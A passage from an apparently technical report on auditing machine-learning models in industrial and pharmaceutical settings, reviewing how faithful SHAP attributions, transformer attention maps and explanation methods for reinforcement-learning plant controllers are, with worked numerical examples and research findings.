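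Finally, a second analyst might use a different method. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. To measure this disagreement, the researchers applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four data sets. Gradients measure how fast a model's output changes with each input.

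For a network trained on criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders in several cases. For a model that classified news sentences, most pairs agreed on the positions of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. Results for images were more mixed. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

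Sampling error is unlikely to explain these differences, given the checks that Krishna and colleagues ran. LIME and SHAP measure different things, so disagreement between them doesn't prove that either is wrong. But it lets a firm choose between explanations, and participants in an online study didn't choose in a principled way. They picked KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Their reasons included the method's theory or publication date and how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

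*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more closely. This could make the explanations in audit files more consistent, but two methods can agree and both mislead, for example when both use the same average as a baseline. A firm that wants to mislead an auditor can also produce attributions that hide what its model relies on.

An auditor can limit the firm's choices by requiring it to name the method, baseline, data encoding and number of samples before it sees any results.

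### Was the reading a good reason?

SHAP uses no information about the plant beyond the model and the baseline data, so even a faithful SHAP value may describe a decision based on a stuck thermometer. Someone who knows the process has to judge whether the sensor was working and whether the controller should have relied on it.

The explanation itself can easily sway that judgment. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork at a company where managers decided that a model was useful because some of its most heavily weighted inputs matched their business intuition. When other inputs looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models don't approach data as people do and may find things that people don't know. No model can fail a review that counts expected results in its favour and excuses unexpected ones.

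Reviewers in a drug factory could avoid this by writing down in advance which features the model should use and which would be grounds for rejection. For the vial camera, cracks would go on the first list, and reflections, labels and the vial's position on the second. A high score for a reflection would then require an investigation, even if somebody could think of a reason for it.

### SHAP as a screen during testing

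The case for SHAP is much stronger when a firm uses it to look for faults, because engineers can use a suspicious attribution to decide what to test next without treating it as proof. Kumar and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, accept that Shapley-based methods might help guide investigations into whether a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data.

The best-known demonstration that attributions can help people find a fault comes from the paper that introduced LIME. It describes a classifier deliberately trained to distinguish wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 students trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME heat maps that highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The fault was planted and very visible, so the result is weak evidence of how often attributions miss faults that nobody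 planted.

SHAP is more dependable for some models than for others. For a linear formula with independent inputs, it recovers each input's effect. For decision trees, interventional TreeSHAP removes the sampling error but not the other problems. The gas alarm and the hold switch are both small decision trees, and their SHAP values were misleading even though they were computed exactly.

The feature review in the draft Annex 22 needs only two of the auditor's four conclusions. It has to establish whether the model relies on particular features across the test data, and the explanations have to be stable enough for two reviewers to see the same features. The reviewers decide whether a feature is sensible, so SHAP doesn't need to show that. The review also doesn't need to predict what would have happened in each case, although changing a feature and rerunning the model is the best way to confirm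 that the model relies on it.

But a firm will mostly use the review to approve models. If it approves the vial camera because the heat maps highlight only cracks, it is assuming that a feature with a low score has little influence. The hold switch and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues both show that this assumption can be false.

A firm can test that assumption. It could take 200 images of defect-free vials, add the reflection to each and run the model again. If the model now rejects 120 of them, it relies on the reflection, whatever the heat maps showed. The firm could do the same for every other feature on the list of grounds for rejection. The test only works for features somebody has thought of, so the heat maps are still worth checking for others.

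## Attention weights as explanations

If the model is a transformer, a firm can use its attention weights instead of SHAP or LIME to produce the heat maps that the draft Annex 22 mentions. Transformers are the kind of network behind large language models and many newer models for images and sensor data. An attention weight is the share given to information from one position when the transformer computes another. The model calculates these weights anyway, so displaying them takes very little extra computation. They are also part of the computation that led to the decision, whereas SHAP values come from a separate method. But a position can have a high weight and hardly affect the output.

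### From queries and keys to a heat map

A transformer divides its input into positions. A position can be a piece of text (a token), a patch of an image or the sensor readings at one moment. The network represents each position as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a series of layers.

Suppose a transformer estimates the remaining life of a pump bearing from hourly vibration readings. To update the vector for the latest hour, it takes four steps:

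1. It calculates a query from the latest hour's vector, and a key and a value from the vector for every hour. Each calculation multiplies the vector by a table of numbers learned in training.
2. It compares the query with each key by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the products. It divides the sum by the square root of the query's length to get a score for that hour.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The weights are therefore positive and add up to 1.
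4. It multiplies each hour's value by its weight and adds up the results.

If q is the latest hour's query, d is the query's length, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value for hour j, then

αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

With only two hours and scores of 2.2 and 0, the weights α are 0.9 and 0.1.

Engineers call one set of these tables a head. Each layer has several heads, which produce different weights because their tables differ. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so it calculates about 2.4 million weights for a text of 128 tokens. That is too many for one chart, so whoever draws the heat map has to pick a head or a layer, or take an average.

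In forecasting, such a map typically shades the past hours or days that got the most weight in a prediction. In remaining-life prediction it marks stretches of the sensor record, and in visual inspection it colours patches of the product's image. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that attention maps for text resemble human reading patterns, which encouraged researchers to treat them as explanations. The bearing map would have the same appeal. An engineer who saw most of the weight on the hour when the bearing began to rattle would conclude that the model had detected the rattle. That makes the map plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful.

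### Why a high weight can mean little

The weights determine how much of each value the head mixes in, but the contribution also depends on how large the value is. Suppose the two hours with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have values of 0.1 and 5. Their contributions are

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The map gives nine-tenths of the attention to the first hour, although the second supplies about 85% of the output.

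Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the same pattern in BERT. Real values are vectors, so they measured the length, or norm, of each vector that a head adds to its output. The markers that separate passages in BERT's input get very large weights, but their vectors are short, so they contribute little. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, but the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so a map of the weights would show almost none of this effect.

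One layer's attention weights can also mislead when layers are stacked. After the first layer, the vector for the latest hour already contains information from other hours, so a later layer that attends to the latest hour also receives that information. Suppose the bearing model has two layers with one head each, and the earlier of two hours can attend only to itself. In the first layer, the latest hour takes 80% from the earlier hour and 20% from itself. In the second, it takes 10% from the earlier hour and 90% from itself. A map of the second layer gives the earlier hour 10%, but following the weights through both layers gives it 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

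The 82% figure still leaves out the residual connections, which add each layer's attention output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. If the old vector and the addition count equally in both layers, the earlier hour's share falls to 43%. But if the old vector is much larger than the addition, attention in that layer changes the vector very little, and this can't be seen from the attention weights.

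Many language models also give a large share of their attention to the first token, which is called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep a model from mixing too much information between positions. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect must still assign them to some token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token suits this purpose. When tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, every later token can attend to the first, while the first never takes in information from any other. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even in text made of random tokens, so the weight on a sink has little to do with what the token means.

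An attention sink can easily be mistaken for a meaningful signal. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports how attention falls with distance in several small language models. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, tokens 95 places back got about 13% of the attention that tokens 5 places back got. At 100 places back, attention jumped to 3.7 times the 5-place level, because the measurement had landed on the first token. If the bearing model had a sink, an engineer could read a similar spike as evidence of a fault 100 hours earlier.

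*BOS Summary* (2026) reviews research that also found sinks on uninformative image patches in vision-language models. An attention map from an inspection camera could therefore highlight an empty section of conveyor that did not affect the result. But deleting suspected sinks from the map could lose information, because the review also cites an argument that they hold information about the input as a whole.

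### The dispute over attention

The main dispute about attention as an explanation began in 2019 with models much smaller than today's. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks with simple attention mechanisms to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their conclusions concern the BiLSTM, a network that reads a text forwards and backwards and carries information from word to word before applying attention.

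Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance if they are faithful explanations. They compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output when they removed each word. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the change in output.

"Attention is not Explanation" also argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test this, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", yet the prediction was the same. There were exceptions, such as when the model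 predicted from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then did tend to change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record were decisive.

The weights correlated much more strongly with gradients in a simple network that didn't mix information between words before the attention layer. For film reviews, the correlation rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing caused the weaker correlations, since the vector at "waste" in a BiLSTM can contain information from the whole review. A transformer with many layers has the same problem.

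Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substitute weights. The network had learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them by hand produced combinations that no trained model had been shown to use. They also pointed out that finding a second explanation doesn't prove the first one false.

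They therefore trained complete new models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although the weights couldn't move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's experiment had suggested. On film reviews, a model with clearly different attention scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.902 for the original. Two vendors could in principle supply models that perform equally well but produce quite different attention maps.

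Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the learned weights contained useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, and 0.404 when every word counted equally. The original weights had therefore identified words that matter for the task. On two sets of news texts, however, the original model did almost as well with fixed equal weights as with learned ones (0.960 and 0.964 on one of them). An attention map explains very little about such a model, because the model barely needs attention.

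None of this establishes which words decided a particular case. Serrano and Smith came closer in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They trained networks to sort reviews by rating and questions by topic, then removed items from the final attention layer, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. If the weights ranked items by importance, a few removals should have been enough.

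Serrano and Smith found that, in their main architecture, removing the item with the highest attention weight left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of cases on every data set. Removing items in order of gradient often changed the decision with fewer removals than removing them in order of attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, attention usually did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

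Their test is the most relevant of the three to an auditor because it measures whether the highlighted items mattered to the model's actual decision, regardless of whether another map would have been equally convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results do show that the weights are far from arbitrary, which is a good reason to look at them when developing a model.

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) shows that, in tasks where the answer depends on only a small part of the input, training can produce an accurate model whose attention fails to identify that part. Training methods that concentrate attention on fewer places helped.

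### Results from modern transformers

The networks in the 2019 dispute had only one or two attention layers. Today's language models have many more, so information has more opportunity to mix. Newer experiments also give little reason to trust these models' raw attention weights as explanations.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested last-layer attention from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One test mostly removed the tokens with high scores, which should change the output a lot if the scores are faithful. The other mostly kept those tokens, which should preserve the output. On the removal test, attention did about as well as random scores: 0.768 against 0.779 for one model, and 0.507 against 0.499 for the other. It beat random scores on the retention test, with 0.493 against 0.427 and 0.461 against 0.365.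 The weights thus contain some information about which tokens the output depends on, but removing high-scoring tokens is about as disruptive as removing tokens at random.

Averaging the weights over all heads can also fail badly. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, about the shortest field goal a player had kicked in a football match. It answered 21 yards and listed all three of his kicks. One head concentrated on exactly those three distances in the match report, while others attended to unrelated text. The average over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

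*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when a language model is told not to use a particular word. When the model would otherwise have been very likely to use the word, "Do not" got an average attention weight of 0.006 whether the model obeyed or not. The forbidden word got 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. So if an AI agent were told not to open a valve, a map showing attention on that instruction would not be evidence that the agent followed it.

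Dangal and Shakya changed the attention itself, pushing four models to attend more to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", tokens that other research suggested help a model use its context. The average weight on these tokens rose by 16–24% over short distances, but predictions did not improve overall. Two models showed no effect, gains and losses roughly cancelled out in a third, and the fourth may have got worse. The largest model had only about three billion parameters, and the tests on the two Llama models used only two random seeds each. The result still fits the two-value example, in which the content of a vector matters as well as the weight on it.

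### Corrected maps

Attention rollout accounts for the mixing of information between layers. It averages the heads in each layer, usually counts the residual connection as half, and multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers, as in the calculation that gave 43%. Because it uses only the weights, it doesn't show when a highly weighted value vector is close to zero. The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also a convention and may not fit the model.

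Kobayashi and colleagues correct for the values instead, by multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector. That gives the right ranking in the two-value example. In a German–English translation system, it also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights alone. This is encouraging, but the test measured agreement with word pairs chosen by people, so it is weaker evidence that the map is faithful to how the system reached its output. A long vector can also have no effect on the decision if another vector cancels it or later layers don't use it.

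Gradient-weighted attention accounts for this by considering whether each contribution pushes the output up or down. Huang and Chan developed a version of it and compared it with eight alternatives. It had the best average on the removal test for both models, with scores of 0.919 and 0.520, although the second was barely ahead of another method's 0.517. On the test that kept the highlighted tokens, it did slightly worse than raw attention for both models. Huang and Chan designed both the method and the scoring, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

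Cohen-Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence for an approach that learns how much weight to give each attention head. They hid random parts of the input in 2,000 training examples, 32 times for each, and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. They used these measurements to learn a coefficient for each head, so that a weighted sum of attention predicts the effect of hiding any part. On new examples, the predictions were about as good as those of methods that repeatedly hide parts of every new input, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where simply averaging attention across heads did poorly.

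*Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should use attention when other methods already measure importance. The question applies to all these repairs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' best answer is speed. Once trained, their method takes less than half the time of a single run of the model, which matters to a firm that wants an attribution for every decision. But training takes about 64,000 runs, and the coefficients are specific to one model, so a firm that retrained its model would have to check them again.

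When speed matters less, researchers can get more direct evidence by switching off a head, setting a weight to zero or hiding a position. These interventions test different things. Setting one weight to zero in one layer still lets information from the input reach the output by other routes, so a small effect doesn't prove that the input was unimportant. Hiding the position in every layer blocks all those routes. For a sensor model, rerunning with a changed reading, as in the SHAP checks, avoids introducing a gap of a kind that was absent from the training data.

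### Attention in an audit file

A firm may cite an attention map as a record of the weights that a specific model version gave to each position for a specific input. The file should name the layers and heads and explain how the firm combined them, since the same two-layer model gave an earlier hour a weight of 10%, 82% or 43% depending on the method.

An attention map can also explain why engineers investigated something. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that attention weights can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its data. If an inspection camera's model attends mostly to the conveyor, engineers can investigate as they would a suspicious SHAP value. They may find that the model relies on the conveyor, or that the patch is only an attention sink.

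An attention map alone can't show that the highlighted reading caused the decision, or that the decision was right. The most dangerous mistake in a plant would be to treat an unhighlighted reading as harmless. If a vibration sensor failed for an hour and the map shows almost no attention to that hour, the firm still can't conclude that the failure didn't affect the estimate, because an hour with a weight of 0.1 can supply most of the output.

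A corrected attention map is more trustworthy if the firm has shown, on its own model and data, that the map predicts how the output changes when inputs change. For an important individual decision, the firm should report the change in output directly. An entry might read: "Attention in the last layer was highest for 02:00–03:00. When we replaced those readings with normal ones, the estimated bearing life rose from 90 hours to 400." The second sentence is evidence that the readings mattered, and the first does not strengthen that evidence.

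## Explaining reinforcement-learning controllers

SHAP and attention maps both explain an output by attributing it to parts of the input. This works fairly well for a classifier, such as one that detects defective vials, because the defect is usually visible in the image. A reinforcement-learning controller chooses actions for their expected later effects, so the reason for an action may not be in any sensor reading.

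### Reasons outside the readings

In the earlier discounting example, opening the reactor's coolant valve wide scored highest only because of its later rewards. An attribution can show the shift supervisor that T1 added 20 points to the opening, but not that a smaller opening would have left the reactor hot for longer, because that comparison isn't an input. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) makes the same criticism of saliency maps (heat maps of the inputs that most affect an action), which leave out what the controller is trying to bring about later.

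A controller's action may also be explained by the reward it was trained on. Suppose a plant's operators halve the deduction for coolant use and retrain the controller, which now opens the valve to 80% instead of 70% on the same readings. SHAP would still divide the whole change between temperature and pressure, even though the extra 10 percentage points come from the smaller deduction.

The reason may instead lie in the training environment. If the simulated coolant pump took a minute to respond, the controller would learn to open the valve early and wide, and would keep doing so in a plant whose pump responds in ten seconds. An engineer who studied only the readings would see an overcautious controller, and would have to compare the simulator with the real pump to find out why.

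### The action, the predicted value and the return

A controller produces at least three numbers that the Shapley formula could divide among the readings. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that earlier studies had applied SHAP to controllers without working out what the results meant. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, then set out a separate calculation for each number:

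- The action is the valve opening or, if the controller chooses among fixed settings, the probability that it picks a particular one.
- The predicted value is an estimate of the return from this point on. Many controllers learn such an estimate during training.
- The return is what the controller actually goes on to earn.

Let x be the current readings, S the group of known ones, π the policy and V the estimate of the return. X is a state that the controller visits in normal running, and E is an average over those states. The payouts are

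action: v(S) = E[π(X) | X_S = x_S]

predicted value: v(S) = E[V(X) | X_S = x_S]

return: v(S) = expected return from x if the controller knows only S at x, and everything elsewhere

To explain a controller's action or predicted value with Shapley values, the analyst averages that output over the possible values of the withheld features, given the known ones, as in conditional SHAP. To explain the return, the analyst has to work out how the controller would act if it saw only some of the features, and what return it would then get. This measures how much the information improves the controller's performance.

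Suppose a controller opens a valve to 60% when a flag shows feedstock A and to 40% when it shows feedstock B. The two feeds are equally common, and either setting earns a return of 100 with either feed. Without the flag, the expected opening is 50%, so when the feed is A, the flag's attribution for the action is +10 percentage points. Its attribution for the return is zero, because a controller without the flag would pick a setting at random and still earn 100. Its attribution for the predicted value is also zero, because an accurate prediction is 100 for both feeds.

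The attributions for the predicted value and the return come apart if the feeds differ in profitability:

| Plant | Return with A, at 60% / at 40% | Return with B, at 40% | Flag's share of the action | Flag's share of the predicted value | Flag's share of the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds equally profitable | 100 / 100 | 100 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| A less profitable at any setting | 90 / 90 | 110 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
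| A less profitable, and needs 60% | 90 / 70 | 110 | +10 | −10 | +10 |

In the plant where A needs 60%, a controller without the flag would choose the wrong setting half the time and earn 80 on average, so the flag is worth 10. The −10 for the predicted value means only that feed A is less profitable, not that the flag is harming control.

Beechey and colleagues found both kinds of error in small games. In one game, the best move is north from every square, so the controller would do equally well without its coordinates. SHAP applied to its predicted values still gave the vertical coordinate −0.5 on the lower row, which is farther from the goal. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, two of the opponent's marks forced the controller to block. Every square got zero credit for the predicted value, because perfect play always ends in a draw, but the opponent's two marks got the most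 credit for the return.

An input's attribution for the return can be negative even when the controller needs that input. In a taxi game, the passenger's destination had a negative attribution before the pick-up. A controller that knew the destination but not where the passenger was waiting would tend to drive to the destination too soon. Removing the destination from the inputs would be a mistake, since the controller needs it once the passenger gets in.

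The taxi game also shows how easily people explain wrong numbers. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the values for the taxi's two coordinates in an earlier paper, which gave a plausible explanation for why one coordinate mattered more than the other. They now say the explanation considered only some of the input combinations that make up a Shapley value.

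### What the controller would do without a reading

All three calculations depend on an assumption about how the controller would act with less information. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a car that turns right at a junction where a sign gives both a direction and a distance. If the car would turn at random without the direction, the direction gets all the credit for the turn. If the car would also turn right given only the distance, the two get equal credit, even though its behaviour with the full sign is the same in both cases.

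For a valve that can take any position, the framework averages the positions. If the feedstock controller had such a valve, hiding the flag would set the valve to 50%, a position the controller never uses. Suppose 50% suited neither feed and gave a return of only 80. The flag's attribution for the return would then be +20, although 60% and 40% were equally good. The zero in the worked example therefore depends on the valve having only two settings.

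The averages are also taken over the states that the policy visits, so retraining can change those states and, with them, the attribution for a decision that stays the same. An auditor who averaged the action's attributions over normal operation would get zero for every sensor, because the positive and negative departures from the average cancel out. Beechey and colleagues prove this for both the action and the predicted value. Averaging the absolute values of the attributions avoids the problem, but then the auditor cannot tell which way a sensor usually pushed the valve.

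### Computing the attributions for a large controller

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained networks to estimate these attributions. One network predicts the value assigned to any group of known inputs, and another uses those predictions to learn the Shapley values. They tested the method on versions of Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with 8 inputs and 53 states, they could calculate the exact Shapley values, and the final estimates had a mean squared error below 0.01.

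The largest version had 36 inputs and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. Training still converged after a similar number of updates, but computing exact Shapley values was infeasible. A low training error in this case shows that one network's Shapley values are consistent with the payouts predicted by the other, which may be wrong. An engineer at the Kawasaki crude-oil unit, which has 930 sensors, would face the same problem on a larger scale.

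Retraining a controller makes it harder to explain. Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks while a controller was still learning. When the controller's behaviour changed quickly, the networks' error jumped if they were updated only once or twice per controller update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50 updates. A firm that retrains daily, as Luo and colleagues did with their cooling networks, would therefore have to check the explanation networks as well as the controller.

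Plants often have plenty of data from older versions of a controller but little from the current one. Reweighting the old data reduced the error in the Mastermind test, but data from the current controller gave better results. The experiments used discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to adapt to continuous actions, but point out that continuous readings make it hard to learn which states the controller usually visits. They have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

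### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

Researchers often explain game-playing controllers with saliency maps of the screen. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about controllers that rested on such maps. For 40 of these claims, the researchers proposed what the controller had learned, not just where it was "looking". They gave further experimental evidence for only 3 of the 46.

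Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind themselves, using two Atari games rebuilt so they could edit the game state. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which produces pictures the game could never show. This is like typing a new number into T1 instead of cooling the reactor. Moving an enemy within the game produces a valid picture.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the controller had learned to aim the ball through gaps. Atrey and colleagues moved the brick pattern sideways, and in another test moved the ball and paddle too. If the controller had learned about gaps in general, the highlighted patch should have moved with the gap. The patch faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right, so it depended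 on where the gap was.

The most useful result for industry in "Exploratory Not Explanatory" comes from Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often highly salient. The paper tested the controller with the score periodically reset to zero, replaced with random numbers, held fixed, or made to count down. The controller earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. Changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated (0.041 to 0.274). The saliency map correctly highlighted an input that the controller should not have needed, but it gave almost no indication of how much harm a corrupted score would do.

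A batch counter could have the same role in a plant. In a simulator where every batch follows the same course, a controller could learn to open the valve when the counter reaches minute 40, regardless of temperature. Changing the counter without changing the simulated reactor would quickly reveal this.

The last test checked whether enemies in Amidar became more salient as they got closer to the player, as they seemed to. Over 1,000 frames, salience had no consistent relationship with distance. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations with distance were all between −0.063 and 0.039. People watching the maps apparently saw a pattern because they expected one.

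The results cover only two simple games and one type of controller, so they don't give an error rate for saliency maps in general. They do support Atrey and colleagues' advice to use the maps for exploration and to test any explanation separately. Later researchers have included such tests in their evaluations. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned and whether the pixels it ranks highest influence the decision.

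*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common way to measure how faithful an explanation of a controller is. As in the removal tests on attention, researchers remove the inputs or moments that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far performance falls. The feedstock example shows a weakness in this measure when performance means the return. Removing the flag would change half of the controller's actions without lowering the return, so a perfectly faithful explanation of the actions would score badly.

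### Splitting the reward into its parts

Reward decomposition explains an action by what the controller expects to gain and lose from it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the method as

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and Q is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Each part c of the reward, such as temperature or coolant use, has its own R_c and Q_c.

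The two valve openings from the discounting example could split like this, with the same discount factor of 0.9:

| Part of the reward | Wide opening, step by step | Small opening, step by step | Return, wide | Return, small | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −1, 0, 0 | −1, −3, −3 | −1.00 | −6.13 | +5.13 |
| Coolant | −4, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −5.71 | −2.71 | −3.00 |
| Total | −5, −1, −1 | −2, −4, −4 | −6.71 | −8.84 | +2.13 |

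The supervisor now knows that the controller expected better temperature control later to outweigh the extra coolant now. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a separate survey with the same title, calls the list of differences a reward difference explanation. When a reward has many parts, a minimal sufficient explanation shortens the list to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If the wide opening also gained 0.40 for steadier pressure, the shortened list would omit it because 5.13 already exceeds 3.00.

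The developer normally has to split the reward before training so the controller learns an estimate for each part. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that a controller trained this way in a highway-driving environment learned about as well as one with a single reward. This result is encouraging but covers only one environment. If the controller is already trained, an engineer could run it in a simulator and add up each part of the reward separately. The totals would describe an action's likely consequences, but the controller would not have used them to choose that action.

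Explanations based on a controller's estimates are only as accurate as those estimates. *xSRL* (2024) tested explanations that show a controller's expected risk, using controllers with added safety mechanisms. The most accurate risk explanations still had a normalised error of 33.2%. An operator who sees "expected risk: low" needs to know that the estimate could be that far off.

Reward decomposition also does not test whether the reward is set correctly. If the plant had set the coolant deduction too low, the controller's trade-off would still look sensible in the table.

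### Replaying a decision with a different action

A counterfactual trajectory shows what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. Suppose the controller opened the valve to 70% when the reactor was at 90 °C. An engineer loads the recorded state into a simulator and runs it twice. With the valve at 70%, the temperature falls to 84 °C after five minutes and 81 °C after ten. At 50%, it rises to 91 °C and then 93 °C. The engineer can then explain that the reactor would have kept heating up at 50%, which is a reason most supervisors could use.

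The engineer has to decide how the simulation continues after the changed action. If the valve stays at 50%, the run shows the effect of holding that position for ten minutes. If the controller takes over again after one minute, it may open the valve further and bring the temperature down, so the original choice looks less important. The engineer should record which of these they simulated.

This method doesn't alter the controller, so it doesn't reduce performance. Its accuracy depends on the simulator, which the engineer can only partly check. If the log shows that the real reactor was at 86 °C after five minutes with the valve at 70%, the simulator's prediction was 2 °C too low. But the engineer can't check the prediction for 50% this way, because the valve wasn't set to 50%. If the replay uses the same simulator as training, a fault that led the controller to learn a bad choice would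 also make that choice look right in the replay.

Controllers that compare actions explicitly, such as the cooling controller that Luo and colleagues built, can offer better explanations. If such a controller stored its predictions for the chosen action and a few rejected ones, an investigator could see the comparison it made. That record would be faithful to the controller's decision process even if the predictions were wrong.

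### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Policy distillation trains a simpler model to imitate a controller. The best-known method for decision trees is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several controllers at once, describes the steps:

1. Run the latest tree in the environment and record the states it reaches.
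2. Ask the original network what it would have done in each state, and add the answers to the training data.
3. Give more weight to the states where a wrong action would be expensive.
4. Train a new tree on the weighted data, repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER runs the tree, not just the network, because a tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would have avoided. The tree has to learn how to recover from them. The weight for a state s is

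weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

or the difference between the return that the network expects and the return after its worst possible action. In an ordinary state with V = −5 and a worst action worth −5.2, the weight is 0.2. In a hot reactor with V = −20 and a worst action worth −70, it is 50.

The weights also show why a high rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose 1,000 test states include 10 with a hot reactor. A tree that is wrong only in those 10 agrees with the network 99% of the time, while a tree that is wrong in 100 ordinary states agrees 90% of the time. If every mistake loses the full weight, the 99% tree loses 500 points and the 90% tree loses 20. A firm that distils a controller should therefore report both the rate of agreement and the loss of return, with dangerous states listed separately.

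Anyone can trace the rules behind a tree's decision, but a large tree is still hard to understand. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER tends to grow trees with too many branching points for people to work through by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an earlier imitation method but still don't give the best performance for their size.

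VIPER also works only with discrete actions, so a plant would have to round the valve opening to fixed steps. Even the reactor formula, which fits on one line, is awkward for a tree, because each question concerns only one reading and each leaf gives one valve opening. For temperatures from 80 to 90 °C and pressures from 5 to 6 bar, a tree needs at least 32 leaves to stay within 2.5 points of the formula, and at least 200 to stay within 1 point.

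A firm can replace the network with the tree, or keep the network and use the tree only to explain it. If the tree runs the valve, its rules are a faithful account of the decision, but performance drops. If the network runs the valve, performance doesn't change, but the tree's explanation is false wherever the two disagree. An auditor should ask which one moved the valve, and whether both would have moved it the same way in the state under review.

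### Explanations of industrial controllers

In a power-grid emergency, people are too slow to control voltage and frequency, and fixed rules may be too inflexible. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (2024) argues that a learned controller's actions must still convince operators and allow a proper investigation of any damage. It mentions researchers who used the deep-network version of SHAP to obtain initial interpretations of a grid emergency controller, but says that explanations of reinforcement learning in energy are not very common.

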